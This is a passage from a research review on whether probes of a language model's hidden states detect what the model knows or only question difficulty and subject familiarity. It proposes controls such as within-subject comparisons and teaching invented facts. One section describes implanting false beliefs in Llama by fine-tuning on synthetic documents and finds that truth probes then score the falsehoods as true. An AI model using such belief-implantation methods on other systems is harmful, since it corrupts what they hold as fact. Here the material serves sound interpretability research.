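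The table also doesn't show that activations contain less information about the model's success than about human difficulty. The human ratings come from large numbers of students, but the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from only five attempts per problem. As the model improves, more problems will tie at five out of five, which makes their order harder to predict. With longer reasoning, more of the outcome also depends on what happens after the probe reads the activations. On other mathematics sets, the linear probe's AUROC for majority answers fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high reasoning, so some of the signal remained in a form that the linear probe could not read.

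All the tasks in the study are mathematics or code, and only the mathematics problems have human ratings. Success on these tasks depends largely on carrying out a series of steps, so the results provide little evidence about whether a probe can detect when a model doesn't know a fact.

Kazei's factual questions allow a rougher version of the same control. Kazei gave all 153 questions about obscure facts the same difficulty label. On these questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best predictor based on the question. The difference is within the noise, but there is no sign that the hidden states added anything once the label was fixed.

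### Shared difficulty in what models say and do

Researchers have also tested for shared difficulty in models' stated confidence. This differs from probing because a model's hidden states may contain information that the model doesn't use when asked how confident it is.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and recorded a yes or no. On factual questions adapted from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a single common factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The common confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with the common factor in performance, but at only 0.23 on questions where the models were divided in both confidence and success.

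Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own confidence, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average confidence of all the models. The group average predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven cases and was almost level in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the group average had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own confidence. This shows that a model's stated confidence is a poor way to get at any information it has about itself, but not that it has no such information, because part of the group's advantage may come from averaging out the errors of individual models.

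In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested behaviour instead, using a game where a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. Ackerman controlled for topic, length and, on the science questions, human-rated difficulty. The partial correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This last control could be too strict, because a model that doesn't know a fact may also guess that few people do.

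### Comparing two answers to the same question

The most direct way to remove difficulty is to hold the question fixed. Kirin did this with a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Across the second set of logic puzzles, adding six question features to the baseline cut the hidden states' gain from 0.153 AUROC to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109).

Comparing two answers to the same puzzle gave a clearer result. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of held-out pairs, against 52% for the baseline.

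This result doesn't show that the probe was reading knowledge. Its success came almost entirely from pairs in which the wrong answer arrived first. It chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. A simple classifier that saw only the prompt and the same 48 tokens of text also chose correctly in 75% of the held-out pairs. Kirin suggests that the model may have been moving quickly towards a wrong answer, which would be visible in its text. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on mathematical word problems and 57% on a second version of the model, both too close to chance to be conclusive.

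This test doesn't work for a pre-generation probe, because such a probe gives every answer to a question the same score. In the three-question example, even a probe that predicted the target's success rates exactly would get half credit for each of the 37 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, an AUROC of 0.5. That result wouldn't show whether the probe reads knowledge or difficulty.

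The closest evidence from Kirin concerns the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which a pre-generation probe takes as input. On the second set of puzzles, adding this state to the question features raised AUROC by only 0.026 (interval −0.010 to 0.058). This is compatible with a small signal or none, and it comes from logic puzzles rather than factual questions.

Experimenters can still hold the question fixed when testing a pre-generation probe if they vary the model instead of the answer. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection...* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that draw a box around an object described in words. When one model was right and another had marked the wrong object, the paper's error signal identified the mistaken model in 60.8% of cases. That signal compares the hidden state with the finished box, so it is not a pre-generation probe. For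 factual questions, experimenters could put the scores of two models' self-probes on a common scale and compare them on the same question. But each probe would also have learned its own model's strong topics from the labels, so the experiment would still need external probes trained on the same labels as a control.

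## Telling knowledge of the answer from familiarity with the subject

Even a signal that is specific to one model may reflect only familiarity with the person, place or work that the question names, rather than knowledge of the answer. Most language models, for example, have learned from a great deal of text about Marie Curie. Such a model probably knows that she was born in Warsaw, but it probably doesn't know her grandmother's name. A probe that reads only the model's familiarity with Curie will give the same high score to questions about either fact, so it will wrongly predict that the model can name her grandmother.

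Familiarity with a subject predicts correctness well across an ordinary set of questions, because models tend to do better on subjects that were common in their training data. Familiarity also differs between models trained on different text. The self-probe's small advantage on factual questions where models disagree could therefore come entirely from familiarity.

### Signs of familiarity inside the model

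In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They looked for directions that were active for only one of the two groups.

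They found such directions at the last token of the subject's name, most clearly in the middle layers. One is active for real names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for invented names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both distinguish real names from invented ones for all four types of subject.

These directions also affect the model's behavior. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It could also refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

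These directions mark whole subjects as known or unknown. A film counts as known even if the model gets two facts about it right and several wrong, so the labels cannot show whether a direction distinguishes between those facts. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a direction whose activity after the question and before the answer predicts errors. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73, and it was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This direction is closer to a pre-generation correctness probe, but its score pools questions about different subjects, so familiarity with the subjects could account for much of it.

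A model's familiarity with a subject is not quite the same as the subject's public fame. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict a model's average accuracy on questions about a subject, using only the model's representation of the subject's name. Across six models, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views.

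Raw page views are a crude measure of fame, so the probe's lead over them does not show that most of its signal is specific to each model. A few pages get far more views than the rest, which weakens a linear correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, with cut-offs. For one model's accuracy in writing biographies, this raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.65, almost level with the probe's 0.66. The probe kept its lead in the other settings, but a fairer comparison would be with a probe on another model's representation of the same names.

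Such a probe also gives only one score per subject. Gottesman and Geva point out that it might estimate a model to be 55% truthful about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name the military academy he attended.

### How far names and nouns go

Ashuach and colleagues measured how much of a correctness probe's success survives without the full question. They extracted the names and nouns from each question and put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]." They then trained new probes on the target model's hidden states for that sentence, still predicting whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The share of performance recovered is

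share recovered = (AUROC with names and nouns − 0.5) / (AUROC with the full question − 0.5)

Averaged over three models, the share was 53.7% on Mintaka, 75.0% on TriviaQA and 73.5% on HotpotQA. On GSM1K, a set of math word problems, the AUROC fell to about 0.49, no better than guessing; words such as "savings account" are little help in predicting how hard a calculation is.

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that much of the signal on factual questions comes from familiarity with concepts. That is plausible, but the nouns can also reveal what the question asks. "What was the name of Marie Curie's grandmother?" may become a sentence about Marie Curie and a grandmother, which still contains the difficult part of the question. The share recovered on MATH was 75.6%, as high as on TriviaQA, although most MATH problems aren't about a person or place. In MATH problems, a word like "eigenvalue" probably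 indicates an advanced topic. The names and nouns in factual questions may also partly indicate general difficulty, and the experiment did not include another model's hidden states as a control.

When a probe recovers 75% of its performance from names and nouns alone, more than a quarter of the information may still remain. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on full questions and 0.69 on names and nouns. By the formula for combining two independent, normally distributed scores, the remaining information would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on its own, which leaves plenty of room for a signal about the particular fact.

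### Errors that look like recall

If a probe reads familiarity with the subject, it should have the most trouble with errors about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 12,293 factual queries on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has a real association between Obama and Chicago, but Chicago is not his birthplace.

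To find such errors, the researchers blocked later tokens from attending directly to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

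They then trained separate detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits.

| Detector | LLaMA: association-driven | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: association-driven | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
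| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every detector works well on unassociated errors and much less well on association-driven ones. Page views alone reach an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87 on unassociated errors, so public fame could explain most of the probes' success there. This also suggests that the weak correlations in Gottesman and Geva understate what page views can predict, since a few extremely popular pages can distort a correlation but not an AUROC.

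A high overall score can hide the failure. Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so a probe that detected them with an AUROC of 0.93 but did no better than chance on the rest would still score about 0.86 overall. Association-driven errors are also more common on popular subjects, making up about 1% of LLaMA's errors on the least-viewed subjects but 29% on the most-viewed ones.

Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained LLaMA to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that had produced association-driven errors. It refused questions it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%.

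They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. However, part of the resemblance between association-driven errors and correct answers comes from their definition. An error counts as association-driven only if it depends on the subject's name at least as much as the average correct answer does. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention results, and point out that altering the hidden states at the name and at the last token also affects both groups strongly. This is additional evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because an answer that changes when attention to the name is blocked will often change when the name's hidden state is altered too.

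The probes' scores of 0.57 to 0.69 on association-driven errors are also above chance, while the scores for page views and answer probabilities are close to chance. Hidden states may therefore carry some information about these errors. That information could be about the individual fact or just the type of question, since models answer some types less accurately than others.

### Is there a signal for individual facts?

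Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, argue that models represent whether they can recall a particular fact. They used prompts about football players, films, cities and songs, such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is", and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token. The probe predicted whether the fact was "known" or "forgotten" with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

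Their data suit this question well, because Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects. But the AUROC pools facts about different subjects, so a predictor that uses only familiarity with the subject could score almost as high.

To see this, suppose that half of the subjects are partly known, with half of their facts known and half forgotten. The other subjects are fully known or fully forgotten in equal numbers, and all subjects have the same number of facts. Now give a predictor the share of facts known for each subject, but nothing about individual facts. It orders a known and a forgotten fact correctly unless both come from partly known subjects. This happens in a quarter of the pairs, where it gets half credit:

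AUROC = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875

No real probe will detect familiarity perfectly, but it can also use other shortcuts, such as the category of the question. Gemma 2 2B knew 67% of the facts about films but only 31% of those about players. Based on the published counts, a predictor given only the category would score 0.67. Tamoyan and colleagues describe balancing known and forgotten facts across the question types within each category, which should reduce one shortcut, but the share of known facts still differs between categories.

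The split between training and test data may also matter. The paper uses 70% of the facts for training and 30% for testing, and does not say whether it keeps facts about the same subject together. With four facts per subject, a random split would leave about 97% of test facts sharing a subject with at least one training fact. The probe could then learn which names go with known facts.

One of the paper's robustness tests is also consistent with the probe reading familiarity with the subject. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.77 when the researchers put other facts about the same subject before the query, but only to 0.85 when the facts were about other subjects. A few facts about an obscure player could make his name look familiar without helping the model recall his birthplace. The paper attributes the drop to a diluted signal, and the unfamiliar format may also have contributed.

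The results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues because the two papers label the difficult cases differently. Tamoyan and colleagues label a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. If a model answers that Obama was born in Chicago, "Honolulu" will probably still be among its top 500 tokens. Tamoyan and colleagues would then call the fact known, while Cheang and colleagues would count the answer as an error. Forgotten facts are probably more like unassociated errors, which Cheang and colleagues' probes also detected, with AUROCs of up to 0.93.

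The papers differ more in interpretation. The phrase "factual self-awareness" suggests that the probe can separate what a model knows about Marie Curie from what it doesn't. A pooled AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show that it can, but researchers could test this with the data on partly known subjects.

### Errors that one model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They compared a model's most probable answer with 15 randomly sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. On science questions, inconsistent errors became less common in larger models, but self-consistent errors did not.

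Self-consistent errors are often particular to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Yet self-consistent errors are harder than inconsistent ones to detect from the hidden states of the model that makes them. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent ones. Adding a probe on another model's hidden states raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by 1 to 8 points.

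These probes read hidden states after the answer, so the other model's states can reflect both a wrong answer and a difficult question. A pre-generation probe has no answer to check, so its scores might be very different. The experiment does show that a model's hidden states need not clearly signal a failure specific to that model. If the target repeatedly gives a wrong answer to a question that other models get right, the question belongs in the disagreement subset, but the target's hidden state may look much as it does during correct recall.

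### A wrong answer does not prove missing knowledge

A correctness probe is trained on whether a model's answers are right, which is an imperfect sign of what the model knows. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined a model's failures to recall facts, layer by layer. In most of these wrong answers, the model never extracted the fact, but in others the correct answer became more probable in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it.

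*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap between knowledge and answers. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states. If hidden states rank the answers better, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

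For about 1,700 questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models and added the correct answer if it was missing. They scored every answer with a linear classifier, trained on other questions, that used the model's hidden states for the question and answer together. On average, the classifier detected 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

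Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so some of this may not count as knowing the fact. The result is still a problem for pre-generation probes. If the model recognises the right answer but gives a wrong one, a probe that predicted success is marked wrong even if it detected the model's knowledge. A model may also answer correctly without knowing the fact, for example by guessing a player's nationality from his name.

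If the aim is simply to predict whether an answer will be correct, one answer per question is enough, and it should be the answer that users will see. For a claim about knowledge, the experimenter should sample several answers to each question, preferably in different wordings, and record:

- the share that are correct
- whether the wrong answers agree with one another
- whether the model can pick out the correct answer from plausible alternatives.

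Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true rate is 50%. Sampling also can't reveal knowledge that the model never expresses, and if one counts only correct answers, a model that consistently repeats the same wrong answer gets the same score as one that has no idea. Asking the model to choose among alternatives can catch some of these cases, but it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

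### Comparing facts about the same subject

The clearest way to separate knowledge from familiarity is to hold the subject fixed and vary the fact:

1. Choose subjects with several facts that have one clear answer and are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues used spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors for this reason.
2. Sample several answers to each question and label the facts as known or unknown.
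3. Put all the facts about one subject on the same side of the split between training and test data.
4. Train the probe on hidden states at the end of the question, where the model has processed both the name and what the question asks.
5. For each test subject with both known and unknown facts, count how often the probe scores a known fact above an unknown one.

Adding up these counts gives a within-subject AUROC, which is the usual AUROC restricted to pairs of facts about the same subject.

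A predictor that relies only on familiarity with the subject gives every fact about Marie Curie the same score, so its within-subject AUROC is 0.5, however well it does overall.

A higher score still isn't enough to show that the probe reads knowledge. Birthplaces are easier than grandmothers' names for almost any person, and a predictor that learns this will do well without access to the model. To remove this difference, the experimenter can look for subjects with opposite patterns:

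| | Birthplace | Spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Actor A | Known | Unknown |
| Actor B | Unknown | Known |

Suppose a model knows actor A's birthplace but not A's spouse, and actor B's spouse but not B's birthplace. A predictor whose score is the sum of a number for the subject and a number for the type of fact must rank the two facts in the same order for both actors. If it ranks birthplaces above spouses, it will be right about A and wrong about B. Across all such crossed pairs, it scores exactly 0.5. A probe can do better only if its score depends on the particular combination of subject and fact.

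Even this could reflect which facts are widely known. If actor B is famous mainly for a marriage, most models will get the spouse right more often than the birthplace. The last control is therefore an external probe with the same labels and crossed pairs.

| What the predictor reads | All pairs | Same subject | Crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the subject | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
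| Difficulty of the type of fact | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How well models in general know each fact | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| This model's knowledge of each fact | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

Only the comparison with external probes can distinguish the last two rows. If a self-probe beat the external probes on crossed pairs, that would be much better evidence of knowledge than a high overall AUROC.

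The 1,865 partly known subjects in Tamoyan and colleagues' data would be enough for a useful first test, once the facts are relabelled from sampled answers. If each subject counts equally and cross-validation tests every subject, the standard error of the average within-subject AUROC is at most 0.5/√1865, or about 0.012. This is precise enough to distinguish a score of 0.55 from guessing. Detecting a self-probe advantage of 0.02 would be harder, especially on crossed pairs, which are fewer. Facts about the same subject are not independent, so the experimenter should resample whole subjects to compute confidence intervals.

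## Teaching the model new facts and rereading the probe

Teaching a model new facts lets an experimenter control what the model knows instead of inferring it from the model's answers. Suppose a probe gives a low score to the question "In which town was Ilse Varnholt born?", about an invented architect. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on text that names the town, then applies the same probe to the same question. If the score rises, the question's difficulty can't be the reason, because the question hasn't changed.

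A question-only baseline will give this question the same score before and after the training, whatever encoder it uses. So will an external probe, because the other model hasn't changed. Neither can therefore predict a change in the trained model's correctness on the question. This is an advantage over comparing predictors on a fixed model, where it is always possible that a stronger question-only baseline would match the probe. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that in earlier experiments, which asked models to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, classifiers given only the input embeddings did as well as the models or better.

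Fine-tuning changes much more than one fact, however, so a higher score isn't enough to show that the probe reads knowledge.

### Running the experiment

1. Choose facts that the model doesn't know, and pick half of them at random for teaching.
2. Train the probe on ordinary questions, then freeze its weights, its layer and any rescaling of the hidden states.
3. Record the model's answers and the probe's scores for all the chosen facts.
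4. Fine-tune the model on texts that state the taught facts in many different wordings.
5. Ask about every fact again, to confirm that the model learned the taught ones and not the others.
6. Apply the frozen probe to the original questions, and compare the score changes for taught and untaught facts.

Invented facts are the safest choice, since no training text can contain them. With real facts, the experimenter has to check whether the model already knows them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) did this by asking each base model 1,000 questions before any fine-tuning. The models answered only 4% to 6% correctly, and some runs also excluded every fact the base model already knew.

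A broken prompt format can produce a score of zero even when the model knows the answers, so each type of question needs some examples that the model can answer. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model answered 53% of questions about household drugs but none of 324 about drugs approved in 2024–2026. This difference may not reflect a cutoff date in the model's knowledge, because the model also failed on all 14 rocket launches from before 2024 and on all five Abel Prize winners, including Andrew Wiles.

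The test of whether the model learned a fact should be worded differently from the training text, because a model can learn to complete a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) used 126 test questions that shared no words with the training questions except essential names. But the probe must read exactly the same question before and after training.

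### Comparing taught and untaught facts

The natural way to analyse the scores is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated one:

effect of teaching = (taught after − taught before) − (untaught after − untaught before)

Here is an invented example with 200 taught and 200 untaught facts:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
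| Average probe score, taught | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.32 |
| Average probe score, untaught | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| Accuracy, taught | 0.04 | 0.84 | +0.80 |
| Accuracy, untaught | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The effect on the score is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. Looking only at the taught facts would overstate it by more than half. The same calculation for accuracy gives 0.80. If the score is meant to be a probability of success, it should have risen by about as much as accuracy, but it rose by only a quarter as much. This probe responds to the new facts but greatly underestimates how much the model has learned.

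Log odds are better than probabilities for comparing the outputs of a logistic regression probe. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.90 only to 0.96. If the taught facts started at 0.50 and the untaught ones at 0.90, this same shift in both groups would look like a teaching effect of 0.17 in the probabilities. Random assignment reduces this problem because both groups should start at about the same level.

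Invented facts also allow a stricter version of the crossed pairs described earlier. The experimenter can teach the birthplace but not the spouse of half the invented people, and the spouse but not the birthplace of the others. The model then becomes more familiar with the names in both taught and untaught facts, and neither birthplaces nor spouses have an overall advantage. With real people, a probe could still succeed on such pairs by detecting which facts are widely known. It can't do that with invented people, because no other model knows any of the facts about them.

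### KEEN before and after fine-tuning

Gottesman and Geva ran a simpler version of the experiment with KEEN, their probe that estimates a model's accuracy on a subject from the subject's name alone.

The researchers chose 20 subjects and retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2-7B for each subject using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains added ones, which here amounted to less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. Without retraining the probe, they applied it to the subject each copy was fine-tuned for and to 256 others.

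On average, accuracy on the taught subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score rose by 0.18. On the other subjects, accuracy fell and the probe's score stayed roughly constant. Relative to those subjects, teaching therefore raised the score by about 0.18 and accuracy by somewhat more than 0.16.

The rise in KEEN's scores after fine-tuning is good evidence that the probe reads something about the model, because the subjects' names and public fame didn't change. But it doesn't show that the probe detects facts. Fine-tuning on paragraphs about a person teaches the model facts and also makes the name more familiar, and either could raise KEEN's single score for that person. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning on text that repeated the name without answering the questions, so it can't separate the two effects.

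### Why the score missed a loss of accuracy

The scores of untaught subjects are harder to explain. If the probe tracks what the model can answer, these scores should have fallen along with accuracy. Gottesman and Geva examined 85 untaught subjects whose scores did not fall. Average accuracy on these subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

These figures overstate how badly the probe did overall, because the researchers selected the subjects for the mismatch. Each lost at least 5% of its accuracy while its score rose or stayed the same. All 85 also come from a single copy of the model, which had trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on passages about one man, Adil Shamoo. The figures show that a large mismatch can occur, but not how often. The result for the 256 other subjects, which were not selected this way, is better evidence of a general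 problem.

The researchers suggest that the model still encodes the information but no longer uses it when answering. To test this, they took hidden states from the upper-middle layers of the fine-tuned model and inserted them near its end, skipping most of the later layers. Moving only the hidden states at the subject's name raised accuracy by 0.24. Moving all the hidden states, and inserting them into the original model instead, raised it by 0.27. Both brought accuracy almost back to its level before training.

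If this explanation is right, KEEN may have correctly estimated what the model had stored, even though it failed to predict the model's answers. But the recovery is probably overstated, because the researchers tried hidden states from four layers and counted a question as correct if any of them produced the right answer. If each layer succeeded independently on 15% of questions, at least one would succeed on 48%. For the subject "Recovery", accuracy was 0.17 before fine-tuning and 0 afterwards, but 0.50 and 0.67 in the two patching experiments. Patching can therefore produce correct answers that the original model did not give. Applying the same four-layer procedure to the original model would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

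A simpler explanation is that the probe reads how familiar a name is to the model. After the model was trained on passages about Shamoo, its accuracy on questions about Alexander the Great fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but the model presumably still recognised his name. A probe that reads familiarity would keep giving him about the same score, and his score hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.59.

### Four control texts

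To find out why the probe's score rises, the experimenter can fine-tune separate copies of the model on different texts. The texts should be equally long, and those about the subject should name it equally often. The table gives the change in score that each explanation predicts for the same questions. If the probe reads only the question's difficulty, none of the texts should change its score.

| Training text | Familiarity with the subject | Having some answer ready | Knowing the correct answer | General effect of training |
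|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | Rises | Rises | Rises | Same change for every text |
| Same subject, without the answer | Rises | No change | No change | Same change for every text |
| Gives a false answer | Rises | Rises | No change, or a fall if the model knew the right one | Same change for every text |
| Unrelated | No change | No change | No change | Same change for every text |

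The text without the answer is the most useful control, and it should otherwise match the text with the answer as closely as possible. For example, it could say that Ilse Varnholt often wrote about the town where she was born, without naming the town. Without such a close match, the probe's output might change only because the model has seen her name alongside the idea of a birthplace.

Teaching the model false answers works as a control only when the facts are real, because the model may then have other knowledge that conflicts with the false answer. If the facts are invented, the true and false texts differ only in which town the experimenter wrote in the answer key, and nothing inside the model could reveal which town that was.

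After a model is trained on a false claim, its hidden states may look much as they do for a true answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that supported false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F. They then trained truth probes on statements of unrelated general knowledge. For most of the implanted claims, the probes classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

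These probes read a statement that includes the answer, so they do not show what a pre-generation probe would do. But they suggest that a correctness probe may score a confidently stored falsehood as highly as a fact. Such a probe would be poor at flagging false beliefs, even if it correctly detected that the model had stored an answer.

### Activation drift

Fine-tuning also shifts hidden states in ways that have nothing to do with the particular fact, and this activation drift can move a frozen probe's score. If h is a question's hidden state before training, h′ the hidden state afterwards and w the probe's weights, the score of a linear probe changes by

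w · (h′ − h)

If training adds the same vector to every hidden state, all scores move by the same amount and difference-in-differences removes the shift. It doesn't fully remove drift that varies between questions. For example, training on text about Ilse Varnholt will probably change the hidden states of questions that contain her name more than other questions' hidden states. Comparing taught and untaught facts about the same person reduces this problem, and so does using training on the text without the answer as a control.

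Drift can also rotate the direction that used to separate correct from wrong answers. The frozen probe will then rank questions badly even if the activations still contain the information. To check for this, the experimenter should regrade the untaught questions and recompute the frozen probe's AUROC on them. The old labels may be wrong because training often damages existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new invented individuals quickly reduced its performance on the ones it had already learned.

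### Frozen and retrained probes

Training a new probe on the updated model to deal with drift would not show whether the original probe reads the model's knowledge or the difficulty of the question.

| Probe | Trained on | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The model before the update | Whether the signal that used to predict success also responds to new facts |
| Refitted on untaught questions | The updated model, without the taught facts | Whether a signal learned from other facts extends to the new ones |
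| Fully retrained | The updated model, including taught facts | Whether the updated hidden states can predict success in any way |

A fully retrained probe can do very well just by detecting which facts the experimenter taught. Suppose the updated model answers 450 of 500 taught questions correctly and 25 of 500 untaught ones. A predictor that uses only whether a question was in the taught group then has an AUROC of 0.93, by the pair-counting method used earlier. The hidden states may well reveal which group a question belongs to, because fine-tuning changes how the model represents the text it has seen.

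Refitting on untaught questions avoids this shortcut while allowing for drift. Slocum and colleagues trained their truth probes this way, using the edited model but facts they had not edited. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true from false. Because the true claims were also implanted, the probes could not separate the two just by detecting traces of fine-tuning. They still identified most of the implanted falsehoods in subjects they had not been trained on, but missed the most plausible ones.

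The frozen probe is the strictest of the three, but drift alone can make it fail, so the experimenter should report the refitted probe too. If the frozen probe responds to the facts but not to the control texts, that result is much more convincing than a new probe's success, because the frozen probe's training could not have included any information about which facts the model would later learn.

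### When self-judgement falls behind

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied how well a model's own judgement keeps up with new knowledge. They asked the model whether it could answer each question correctly and used the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. The score comes from the model's output rather than a probe on its hidden states, but the before-and-after comparison is the same.

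In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on facts raised the accuracy of all seven models but lowered the AUROC of the yes-or-no score for six of them. The largest fall was for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519. In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B the answers to 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on those questions and on 1,000 others:

| | Taught: before | Taught: after | Untaught: before | Untaught: after |
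|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.680 | 0.874 | 0.672 | 0.546 |
| AUROC of the yes-or-no score | 0.702 | 0.458 | 0.688 | 0.519 |

After training, the model judged almost every question answerable. It was as confident about the untaught questions, where its accuracy had fallen by almost 13 points, as about the taught ones, where its accuracy had risen by 19 points. Without the untaught questions for comparison, this confidence might look like awareness of new knowledge.

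Much of the damage came from the training method. Fu and colleagues also tried a gentler method in which the model generated its own responses and the training corrected only the wrong answers within them. Accuracy on untaught questions then stayed at 0.679, and the AUROC of the yes-or-no score fell only to 0.603, compared with 0.519 under the original method. A weak result from one fine-tuning method therefore doesn't show that self-judgement can never follow new knowledge.

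The paper also directly compares a frozen predictor with a retrained one. The researchers taught the model three successive groups of facts. After the first group, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to improve the model's yes-or-no answers, and then froze it. On the same 1,000 untaught questions, this adapter's AUROC fell from 0.798 in the first round to 0.776 in the second and 0.754 in the third. An adapter retrained in each round stayed at about 0.80. The final gap of 0.043 is probably too large to be noise, and it shows that a frozen predictor can get worse even on questions about facts the model was not taught. It does not show whether either adapter recognised the new facts, because the test questions were not about them.

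No published experiment seems to have taught a model invented facts and then applied a frozen pre-generation correctness probe to questions about them. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe to measure how much knowledge a model retains, but the probe reads the question together with a proposed answer, so it tests recognition rather than recall. *LUMOS* also reports only the average score for correct answers, which would be high even for a probe that gave every answer a high score.

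### Putting the answer in the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues tested a version that needs no further training. Their 52-billion-parameter predictor, trained only on questions without accompanying text, gave an 18% chance of a correct answer to "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%.

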